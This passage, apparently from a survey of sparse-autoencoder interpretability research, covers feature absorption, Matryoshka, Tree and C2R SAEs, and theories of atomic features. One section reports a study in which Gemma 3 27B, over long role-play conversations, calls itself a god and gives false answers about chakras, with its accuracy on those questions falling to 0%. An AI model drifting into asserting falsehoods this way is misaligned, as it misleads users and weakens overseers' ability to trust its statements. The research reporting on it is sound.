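With 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for the BatchTopK dictionary. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE learned separate latents for Lily and Sue, while its latent for female names still activated on all of them. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these faults come from short-sighted training objectives rather than from fundamental limits of SAEs.

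But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which makes them prone to hedging. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues point out that it adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder weights, whereas absorption subtracts some. They tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. This produced nearly perfect latents in a toy example and improved several benchmark scores on Gemma 2 2B. But they also show that one weight can't always balance the errors for every feature. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and differ between training runs. After seven rounds of training and selection, they kept a reusable core of only 197 latents, though that number also depends on how strict their selection was.

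*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the activation rule by letting a latent that has a parent be active only when its parent is. For example, if the female latent is the parent of the Lily latent, the Lily latent can't be active without it. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the more general latents also have to reconstruct the activation vector without the more specific ones. During training, the method moves dead latents to parents that are very active or leave large errors. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had less absorption than a TopK SAE and about as little as a Matryoshka SAE, and they reconstructed activations better than either.

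Tree SAEs still have many dead latents, and some of their parent and child latents are barely related. In one dictionary, a parent latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was also weakly active whenever its child, a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", was active. A parent can satisfy the activation rule by being active where its label doesn't apply, which is the opposite error to absorption.

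In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a flat dictionary and change the penalty. They argue that absorption occurs because ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation (C2R), instead squares each latent's activations, sums the squares over a batch of inputs and takes the square root.

If four of 100 female words are "Lily", then without absorption the female latent has an activity of 1 on all 100 words and the Lily latent has an activity of 1 on those four, for a total of 104. With absorption, the total falls to 96 + 4√2, or about 101.7, so absorption lowers the L1 penalty. The corresponding sum in C2R is √100 + √4 = 12 without absorption and √96 + √8, or about 12.6, with it, so absorption raises it. C2R then multiplies this sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, so perpendicular latents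 incur no penalty.

Jin and colleagues prove that the first part of this penalty discourages absorption, but only under a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. The other pairs already had little absorption. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features with similar directions.

They compared absorption rates on three models, with 100 latents active on average. They included OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions without considering activity. The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs.

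| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption on Gemma and Llama, while C2R preserved the outputs of all three models slightly better. Neither method removed absorption completely.

### The network or the objective?

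Absorption is mainly evidence about the training objective. It appears in artificial data whose features have fixed directions by construction, so we should expect it even if atomists are entirely right about the network. Changing the loss also removes most of it without changing the network. For "short", the model used the same S direction that the probe had learned from words in general. The latent had an exception for "short" that the network's own feature apparently lacked. If anything, this supports fixed directions, though it is only one example of a very simple feature.

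The absorption rate still varies between networks. With the same type of SAE, it was 0.191 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.007 on Qwen3 8B. The two models may represent spelling differently, but they also have different vocabularies, and the researchers tested different layers, so the gap is hard to interpret.

A gap in a latent also doesn't prove that the network represents the general feature there. An SAE that absorbs the female direction and one that doesn't both perfectly reconstruct the same vector for "Lily". Bussmann and colleagues say that the gap at "Lily" obscures that the model treats Lily as a female name. That is very plausible, but confirming it would take the kind of intervention that Chanin and colleagues performed on "short". A general latent without gaps doesn't prove that the network uses the feature either. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE has too few latents to represent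 everything separately, so training strongly favors broad latents whether or not the network uses the corresponding features.

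## The argument that atomic features exist and can be recovered

Splitting, merging and absorption all make a latent depend on the dictionary it belongs to. The network could still have one correct list of features, which different dictionaries capture more or less well. Accurate reconstruction can't settle whether it does, because quite different dictionaries can describe the same activations when features are correlated or hierarchical, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out. The best case for a single correct list is the theory of atomic features that Peng and colleagues published in October 2026. They argue that if a suitable form of the linear representation hypothesis is true, the list is unique, and SAEs recover more of it as they get wider.

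### Why the list would be unique

The theory starts from one postulate, an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis. There are *M* directions in total, no strength is negative, and at most *K* features are present in any one input. The directions also have to differ enough for a vector to determine which features it contains. With $F$ for the matrix of directions, this means that

$$\lVert F u\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert u\rVert$$

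for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list of numbers $u$ with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. If two different lists of *K* features gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2*K* nonzero entries and $F$ would turn it into zero, which the condition forbids. The toy vector (3, 1) broke this rule, since it was both 3 of latent A plus 1 of latent B and 2.25 of A plus 1.25 of C.

Peng and colleagues compare this dictionary with any rival dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly and meets the same condition. They assume that every set of *K* features occurs together in some inputs, in widely varying proportions. Under this assumption, a rival with fewer than *M* directions must use at least 2*K* of them on some input. Every rival must use at least *K* directions on some input, and a rival with the same *M* and *K* is the same dictionary in a different order.

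In the simplest case, each input contains only one feature. The doubling arises because a dictionary that lacks one of the directions has to combine at least two others to represent it.

A geometric argument shows why the list is unique when each input contains two features. Inputs that contain blue and square in varying strengths fill part of a plane, and so do inputs that contain blue and round. A rival list that uses two directions per input needs a pair for each plane. The planes meet only along the direction for blue, so the two pairs must share that direction. The argument works only because blue occurs with different shapes. If every blue thing were square, there would be one plane, and many other pairs of directions in it would fit the inputs equally well.

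Leaving features out usually far more than doubles the number of directions a dictionary needs on some input. For almost any choice of directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, an exact dictionary with 10% fewer directions needs more than 300 of them on some input. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their main theorems and verified the results in the proof checker Lean, so any doubts concern the assumptions. The theorem doesn't show that a real network meets them. They acknowledge that, because dictionaries vary so much in practice, one could even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

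### What a small dictionary recovers

Real SAEs are probably much narrower than the full list of atoms, and they only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. As a dictionary gets wider, it recovers more of the atoms, starting with the most common ones in the training data.

Their example is someone with a very limited vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. This person might coin the word "sidewalktree" to describe the usual scene with one word instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need to combine it with a second new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" make a vocabulary of the same size and describe the lone tree with one word. Peng and colleagues see similar pressure in natural languages, nearly all of which have words for things like rivers, knees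 and the colour red. These words can match only loosely across languages, though. French, for example, has one word for a river that reaches the sea and another for its tributaries.

More formally, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, with the features numbered from most to least common. A dictionary of $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or on the total number of features. In other words, the feature has to be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. This is a weak guarantee. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, then making the dictionary 100 times wider guarantees only about 10 times as many atoms. SAEs did much better than that when Peng and colleagues trained them on simulated data with known atoms.

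The recovery principle is compatible with the example of the blue square, where merging two features always lowered the loss, because the two use different sparsity rules. Peng and colleagues assume that the SAE may use as many latents per input as there are features present, and that only reconstruction error counts, so using fewer latents brings no benefit.

Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty, which favors merging features whenever the dictionary has room. This is largely why Dorrell's theory predicts endless splitting where Peng and colleagues predict stability. The two theories agree about independent features, because an L1 dictionary can also keep features separate if each still takes its full range of values when the others are absent. Which theory better describes a trained SAE depends on the SAE's sparsity setting, and nobody knows how many features a real activation vector contains.

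### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines, for example, can use to find texts with similar meanings. They embedded about 90 million texts, such as questions, answers and encyclopedia passages, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

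If small dictionaries contain real atoms, larger ones should contain them too. The team counted a decoder direction as persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. The main dictionaries in the table allowed 32 active latents at the two smaller widths and 64 at the largest. As a check, the team replaced them with dictionaries that allowed 128.

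| Width | Gemini, main | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, main | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the directions in the main dictionaries of 4,096 latents are persistent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wider dictionaries simply replace broad latents with narrow ones. Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

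But 4,096 is the most favourable width in the table. At 32,768, most directions failed the test, even though they needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. Some of these failures come from training noise, since two Gemini dictionaries of that width, trained from different random starts, shared only 54.5% of their directions.

The theory also implies that common latents persist more often than rare ones. They did, though the relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. This is only modest support for the theory, because training includes more examples of common patterns, so an SAE would probably learn them more reliably even if they weren't atoms.

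Peng and colleagues then compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different data, including one trained on Wikipedia-based datasets and one trained without them. Depending on the pair, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. For comparison, they used principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%.

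Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because they must be perpendicular, and a small change in the data can rotate components that capture similar amounts of variance. Still, the comparison shows that overlapping subject matter doesn't by itself produce matching directions. How many latents would match if the network had learned nothing remains untested. Shuffling the network's weights, as Bricken and colleagues did with their language model, would measure this.

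The dictionaries for the two embedding models also partly matched. Across the two models' largest dictionaries, about 11,000 pairs of latents, or roughly 8% of each dictionary, had activity correlated at 0.7 or higher. The pairs included latents for sign languages, mechanical bearings and a genus of flowering plants. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may represent the same atoms along different directions.

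They also checked whether wide dictionaries contain both general and specific latents. Their categories were the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that identified it best on half of the data and scored it on the other half. Average F1 scores were highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level, from continents to countries and from kingdoms to genera. In the largest Gemini dictionary, they found 114,762 pairs in which a broad latent was usually active when a narrower one was, such as music and jazz, or jazz and John Coltrane.

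The test on continents worked only because each input asked what continent the city was in. Without that question, no dictionary had a latent that reliably detected the continent. So even where a general feature seems to exist, whether it is present in the vector for a city can depend on the rest of the text.

### Molecules that split into atoms

Peng and colleagues explain splitting and merging using "molecules", their term for latents whose directions combine several atoms. Suppose the network has atoms for pets, cats and dogs, and the pet atom is present whenever the cat or dog atom is. The result depends on how many latents the SAE has available for these three atoms.

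| Latents for the family | Directions | Active on cats | Active on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | mostly pet, with some cat and dog | the only latent | the only latent |
| Two | pet + cat; pet + dog | pet + cat | pet + dog |
| Three | pet; cat; dog | pet and cat | pet and dog |

Two latents are enough for perfect reconstruction, but neither is active on both animals, so the pet latent seems to have disappeared. It returns when there are three latents. The two-latent solution also uses only one latent per input, so an SAE with too strict a limit on active latents might learn that solution even if it had room for all three.

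The Gemini dictionaries showed this pattern for words that begin with "a". For each word beginning, the next table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent was active.

| Width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, the dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions included some of the general "a" direction. With 131,072, the general "a" latent again covered nearly all of these words.

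However, the largest dictionary was also less sparse, with 128 active latents instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. The experiment therefore doesn't show that greater width alone restores a lost latent. Peng and colleagues accept that an overly strict limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This explanation fits the theory but makes it harder to apply, because one has to know the right limit.

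Molecules could also explain why some latents have several loosely related meanings. One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and questions about the *Transformers* films and toys. Its direction was close to a weighted sum of 17 directions from the largest dictionary, including separate ones for the word "transform", the franchise and the electrical device. Another of the 17 was for change in general, but many texts that activated that latent did not activate the mixed one. The parts of a latent's direction therefore don't reliably predict when the latent is active.

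Peng and colleagues described the molecules in terms of the largest dictionary's latents, so each of those latents counts as an atom by construction, even though a wider dictionary might divide it. The matching threshold of 0.7 also allows a molecule in one dictionary to match an atom in another, because the pet + cat molecule has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the pet atom. Matching by activity gave fairly similar results, which suggests that such matches explain only part of the persistence.

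If the molecule account is right, it weakens Grindrod's return to holism, which relied on related features having similar directions. Peng and colleagues think that related latents often have similar directions because they are molecules that share an atom. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionary, for example, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and all three may contain an atom for the San Francisco area. Separating the atoms should then make the directions less similar. For the latents that best detected "a" prefixes, the median similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072. The theory predicts this drop, but the comparison covers only 22 latents at each width, and nobody has yet shown a similar drop for the landmark latents.

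### Do features combine freely?

The uniqueness theorem requires every set of *K* features to occur together somewhere. In real text, features often exclude or imply each other. For example, no word begins with both "a" and "b", and every labrador is a dog. The recovery principle requires less, since it allows features that never occur together as long as no feature implies another. But in each combination that does occur, every mixture of weak and strong features must be possible.

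Holists deny something close to this. If being an animal is part of what "squirrel" means, a network may never represent a squirrel without also representing an animal. We then can't tell from the data what *squirrel* contributes by itself, and we can divide the vector between *squirrel* and *animal* in more than one way. The theorem therefore gives the clearest answer when features depend least on one another.

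That doesn't make the argument circular, because language does recombine ideas a great deal. Fodor and Pylyshyn used such recombination to argue that thoughts have reusable parts. Peng and colleagues' theorem implies that enough recombination would also make those parts identifiable. But the theorem assumes that features have fixed directions, so it is not an argument against Smolensky's view that a part's vector changes with its context.

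Peng and colleagues have a version of the recovery principle for hierarchies, in which a parent feature is present whenever one of its two children is. A wide enough dictionary then has a latent that is active on nearly the right inputs for each of the three features, provided the family is common enough. Their directions, however, are no longer unique. With $z_p$ and $z_c$ for the strengths of parent and child and $a_p$ and $a_c$ for their directions,

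$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

for every $\lambda \ge 0$. In the example of female words, the vector for "Lily" was $w + l$. With $\lambda = 1$, it becomes 2 of $w$ plus 1 of $l - w$. The female latent and the Lily latent are active on the same words as before, so their labels needn't change. But steering with the Lily latent would now subtract the female direction.

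A $\lambda$ of −1 would produce absorption, with the female latent inactive on "Lily". The theorem rules this out by assuming that a child feature is sometimes stronger than its parent, in which case the parent's latent would need negative activity. In the simple example, both features always have a strength of 1, so absorption remains possible. Whether a wide SAE can avoid absorption therefore depends partly on how feature strengths vary in the network, which the theory has to assume.

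These theorems also may not apply to ordinary SAEs. The recovery principle covers only dictionaries whose loss is reasonably close to the best possible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the nearly linear encoder of a typical SAE may not be expressive enough to find the best sparse description, because finding it is difficult even when the dictionary is known. The paper adds that researchers don't know whether trained dictionaries meet the kind of condition that uniqueness requires.

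### Atoms as nearly perpendicular directions

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, tried to measure such a condition. They define atoms as directions that are almost perpendicular to each other under a corrected measure of angle. Ordinary angles are partly arbitrary, because one can stretch or skew a model's final activation space and adjust its output weights to match without changing any prediction.

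Let $\mu$ be the greatest similarity between any two atoms. If each activation vector uses at most *K* atoms, its description is unique when

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

With *K* = 10, for example, every similarity has to be below about 0.053. This uniqueness is more limited than that in Peng and colleagues' theorem. A given dictionary can describe each vector in only one way with *K* atoms, but a different dictionary might describe the same vectors just as well.

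Hu and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They report that more than 99.8% of their atoms meet the condition on average, compared with 68.2% of the latents in public SAEs and 0.5% of neurons. These percentages are generous because the condition concerns the most similar pair of atoms, but the calculation leaves out a small share of the most similar pairs. A dictionary of 30,000 atoms has about 450 million pairs, so leaving out 0.2% of them ignores 900,000.

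The training data are a bigger problem. For each layer, the training set had one activation vector for each of 20,391 names of people, places, products and other entities. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had more than 30,000 latents, which is more than the number of training vectors. The SAEs accounted for 99.9% of the variance, but that is weak evidence for atoms, because an SAE with a latent for every data point could do equally well.

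Some of the atoms are easy to interpret. In the fourth layer of Gemma 2 2B, one atom is active only on Chinese cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. But another is active only on Beijing and Cadbury, and a third is active on Mac OS, *Brief Encounter* and Rossini's opera *Le comte Ory*. Hu and colleagues say that an atom need not correspond to a human concept. Their examples show that a dictionary can do very well on a mathematical test of uniqueness and still contain atoms with no sensible label.

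### Stability without a context-free meaning

Peng and colleagues produced latents that are mostly easier to label, but they tested only vectors for whole texts and suggest testing residual streams next. The difference matters for the dispute about context because a word's residual-stream vector depends on the words before it, and later layers use that vector. A whole-text embedding has no surrounding text that could change it, and no later layers in which the same feature could have different effects. Developers also train embedding models to place similar texts close together, which may favour simple sums of topics.

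Even in these embeddings, a stable latent can be hard to label accurately. Peng and colleagues matched a pair of latents between Gemini and Nemotron, with a correlation of 0.79, and labeled it "butter". Both latents are active on a text about cookies made with butter, but also on West Buttercreek Airport and on the butterfish, an eel-like fish. The Gemini latent is slightly more active on the fish (0.163) than on the cookies (0.158). Both latents for mechanical bearings are also weakly active on *Bearing an Hourglass*, a fantasy novel.

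These latents seem to respond partly to spelling. A broader label, such as "butter and words that contain it", might fit in every context, so the examples don't refute fixed labels. But the agreement between two models is evidence only that both distinguish roughly the same texts, not that the obvious description of those texts is right.

Persistence is also weak evidence for fixed directions. Even if Smolensky is right about coffee, a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for coffee in cups and another for coffee in cans. If cups of coffee were common in the training data, the cup latent could persist in every larger dictionary and appear in dictionaries trained on other texts, just as an atom would.

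## How context changes what activates a latent

When a latent is active on something its label doesn't cover, or inactive on something the label does cover, there are three possible explanations. The label may be wrong, as "butter" probably was for the latent that was also active on butterfish. The latent may mix features that the network represents separately, like Peng and colleagues' latent for mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Or the network may use one direction for different things in different contexts. For example, it could use a direction for plural nouns in ordinary prose and for closing brackets in code, as long as later layers could use the rest of the vector to distinguish the two.

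Better labels would correct the mislabeled latents, and a better dictionary would separate the mixed ones. Only a direction whose content changes with context would be direct evidence against fixed meanings in the network, because interpreting it would require looking at other directions too.

### Building the context into the latent

Some of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found are active throughout one kind of text, such as DNA sequences. Others are active on a particular token in one kind of text, such as "<" in HTML. These token-in-context latents were surprisingly common, and one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred that responded mainly to "the". The more specialised of these promote different next words. One for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", while one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

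An atomist can use these latents to answer the charge that meanings vary with context. They would say the feature is "'the' in abstract algebra" rather than "the", and that it means the same wherever it occurs. This answer is consistent, but an atomist could add the context to the description whenever a latent behaves unexpectedly, so no observation could count against fixed labels. The answer is informative only if the longer description is still reasonably short and correctly predicts the latent's activity on new texts.

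The list of contexts may also never end. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) models a network's possible inputs as points on a lattice and links neighbouring points where the same rule gives the right output. Large clusters of linked points contain smaller clusters, which can contain still smaller ones. The features that identify contexts then form a tree, and in principle their number grows without limit as models and data sets grow. Real text isn't a random lattice, but mathematics also divides into algebra, algebra into group theory, and so on, and it is hard to say which of these levels would contain the basic contexts for "the".

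Bricken and colleagues mention a more compact description, which they credit to Elhage and colleagues. It would treat the token-in-context latents as a two-dimensional family, with the token on one axis and the context on the other. If that works, tokens and contexts are better candidates for atoms than their combinations.

The token in a label can be misleading too. The latent labeled "the" in mathematical prose also activates on words like "special" and "this" when they come before a mathematical noun. A better label would describe what is likely to follow. Adding more context to the old label would not have corrected it.

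### Words with several senses

A test in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For example, "space" refers to outer space in one sentence and to a gap between someone's teeth in the other. For each pair, the researchers recorded which latent was most active on the word in each sentence. Ideally, the top latent changes if and only if the word's meaning does.

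The SAEs were trained with about 25,000 latents on the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small, using three activation rules. One was JumpReLU, which works like ReLU but also sets small positive activations to zero. The F1 score in the table is high if the top latent stays the same when the meaning is the same and changes when the meaning is different. The last row shows what an SAE would score if its top latent never changed.

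| SAE type | Top latent stays the same when the meaning does | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90% | 0.76 |
| JumpReLU | 98–99.5% | 0.66–0.67 |
| TopK | 62–88% | 0.62–0.66 |
| Top latent never changes | 100% | 0.67 |

Only the ReLU SAE did better than the trivial strategy. But these SAEs were unusually dense. The ReLU SAE averaged 531 active latents in a space of only 768 dimensions, and the JumpReLU SAEs averaged over 700. They were also trained on sentences from the same data set as the test. The ranking therefore may not hold for the sparser SAEs that most people use.

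Public SAEs, which other groups had trained on general text, did no better. In one for Gemma 2 2B, the top latent changed in 30% of the pairs with different meanings and 26% of the pairs with the same meaning, so it was almost useless for telling which sense of the word was meant. For a GPT-2 Small dictionary, the figures were 38% and 6%, which is a clear difference.

The most active latent may be the wrong one to look at, so this result may be weaker evidence against fixed labels than it appears. In the earlier toy example, "bank" had one latent for the word, one for finance and one for water. If the word latent had been the strongest in both sentences, the SAE would have failed this test even though its other latents separated the senses perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that the top latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active latents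 instead. They also found that the top latent distinguished senses better from about the sixth layer on, so some failures in earlier layers may occur because the network has not yet computed which sense applies.

### Texts that ought to activate a latent

People usually label a latent by looking at passages that activate it, so they can miss similar passages that don't. To test for these, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 activating passages for each latent and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activated it.

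GPT-4.1-mini received no description of the latent, because with one, a failure could mean either that the description was wrong or that the latent had missed a case. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions had made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often too general, which means that wrong labels are part of the problem.

Latents also fail to activate on some texts where they should. The study covered latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with high automated interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth. The new texts seem to be fine. Human judges compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it, and rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from those passages. Real activating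 passages got that rating 83% of the time.

Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Sensitivity also fell with width among smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption would produce this pattern, but Tian and colleagues did not measure how much of the decline it explains.

The true figures are probably worse. The study excluded rare latents and latents that often stopped activating when the passage was cut to ten tokens on either side. These exclusions removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. A latent that needs more than ten preceding tokens depends on context, so the second exclusion tends to remove the latents most relevant to this question.

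### New meanings in a prompt

Missed cases are faults in latents, and the network's own features might still have fixed meanings. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's representations change within a prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an arrangement of words that it could not have learned in training. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a square grid and took a random walk between neighbouring positions. The prompt was just the list of words in the order of the walk. As the list grew, the model became better at continuing with a neighbour of the last word, and its average vectors for the words moved into the shape of the grid. In another experiment, the words formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were fairly close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in a late layer, matching their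 positions in the ring.

Park and colleagues took the idea from conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. Their result fits holism, because the new position of "apple" depends on the surrounding words in the prompt. But the vector for "apple" can change without changing the content of any direction. As with "bank", the network may combine the same features in different amounts.

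A version of the experiment with the days of the week supports that reading. The model already represents the days as a ring in their usual order, and the researchers gave it a prompt that arranged them in a different ring. The usual ring remained in the two directions along which the vectors varied most, and the new ring appeared in the next two. The network seems to have added the new arrangement without disturbing the old one.

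It is less clear what the directions for a new arrangement mean. In one prompt such a direction might separate "apple" from "sand", and in another "Monday" from "Thursday". A label naming either pair of words would be true in only one of the prompts, but "position in the arrangement so far" could be true in both. Similarly, the English word "here" refers to different places on different occasions but keeps the same meaning. However, the researchers identified the directions separately for each prompt, so we don't know whether the network reuses them. If it used new ones every time, a fixed dictionary couldn't have a latent for each.

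It is also unclear whether the words have acquired new meanings for the network in any strong sense. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often cannot flexibly use what they have learned in context. The network may therefore make less use of a neat grid in its activations than the grid's appearance suggests.

### Claims that change sides in a conversation

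Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best candidate for a direction whose content changes, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and trained a linear probe to separate factual answers from false ones. They then added a conversation before the questions and applied the same probe.

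Their first test was a short prompt about "opposite day", in which the user asks for the opposite of the real answer. With this prompt, the probe rated false answers to basic science questions as more factual than true ones. The direction was probably mislabeled. It may have represented the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true one. The team therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to work in both situations.

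The new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, an AI system discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. On questions about the conversation's topic, the probe came to score false answers as more factual than true ones, while its scores for general questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0% after the chakra conversation, though its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The effect on the probe was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may be more prone to it.

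Lampinen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume an SAE's latents keep the same meaning throughout a text. That is good practical advice, but the experiment doesn't show that the direction's content changed. If the direction had come to mean "false", the ratings for general questions should have flipped as well. Instead, the network moved particular claims from one side to the other. The label "true according to the role being played" would fit before and after, and there is good evidence for it. In a conversation where two AI systems argued about whether they were conscious, the ratings swung back and forth with the speaker. Stories that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation.

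A probe that mixes two features would produce the same flip. Suppose its reading is $t + 2r$, where $t$ is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and $r$ is 1 if the claim fits the current role and −1 if it doesn't.

| Situation | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Mystic who believes the false claim | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |

Both features keep their meanings throughout, but the label "factual" is wrong in the second row. Training on opposite-day examples doesn't necessarily remove the role feature, because an assistant that has agreed to say the opposite is still playing the role of someone who knows the right answer.

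To show a real change of content, one would need a direction that no single label fits in both contexts and that later layers use differently in each. Lampinen and colleagues report that steering can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, but they steered at a different position in the text from the one they probed. They also tested only a few conversations, and they used probes rather than SAE latents. Which explanation is right matters little to anyone who hoped to use the direction as a lie detector.

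### SAEs that model time

Standard SAEs ignore correlations between successive tokens, which can be very strong. According to *Priors in Time*, the vectors for the previous 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's vector. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar effect for individual latents. After a latent has been active, some signal along its direction remains in the vectors for later tokens. Adding a contribution from past activities improved the reconstruction of those vectors, but using activities from shuffled documents did not. A latent can therefore be inactive while its direction is still present in the vector.

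In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use this continuity in training. A fifth of their latents must reconstruct the vector on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE. An extra loss term favours similar activity in these latents on neighbouring tokens and different activity on unrelated texts. They joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita into one text. The most active of these latents changed mainly at the boundaries between passages, while those of an ordinary Matryoshka SAE changed almost from token to token.

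The loss rewards smooth activity, so smoothness alone proves little. The probe results are better evidence. Probes identified a question's subject much better from these SAEs than from ordinary ones, and identified parts of speech about as well. If a text's subject is available separately from its individual words, the way researchers train SAEs may be a large part of why there are so many latents like "'the' in algebra".

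*Priors in Time* proposes a different method, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder, and describes both with the same dictionary. On Park and colleagues' word grids, the predictable part reproduced the grid clearly, while standard SAEs did so only partly. The paper also tested replacing the vector for one word with the predictable part for another. The model's next-word predictions then changed as the grid implied for four of the nine words, compared with none when the same edit was made with standard SAEs.

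They also tried sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. When they grouped the words by similarity, the groups based on SAE latents fit the misleading reading, and those based on the predictable part fit the correct one. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because at "man" the model has not yet received the words that settle the meaning, as with the "bank" of earth. A latent for the noun is reasonable at that point.

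Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both still give each latent one fixed direction. They change the assumptions about when a latent is active, so their successes aren't evidence against fixed directions in the network.

*Priors in Time* also gives a reason why latents may switch on and off when little has changed in the network. As a text goes on, the activation vectors vary along more dimensions, but standard SAEs are built on the assumption that about the same number of latents is enough for every token. The paper proves that if the vectors around some point vary in at least as many dimensions as the SAE can have active latents, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for nearly identical vectors. The active latents could then change abruptly while the network's representation moved only a short way along a smooth surface.

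## Concepts represented as circles, curves and other shapes

Networks often seem to represent ordered families of concepts, such as days of the week, temperatures, colours and years, as curves or surfaces on which neighbouring points stand for similar values. Researchers call these shapes concept manifolds. They bear on atomism because a point on a shape seems to get its meaning from its position relative to the other points, as in Churchland's state-space semantics. A list of separately labelled latents omits those positions.

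### The circle of weekdays

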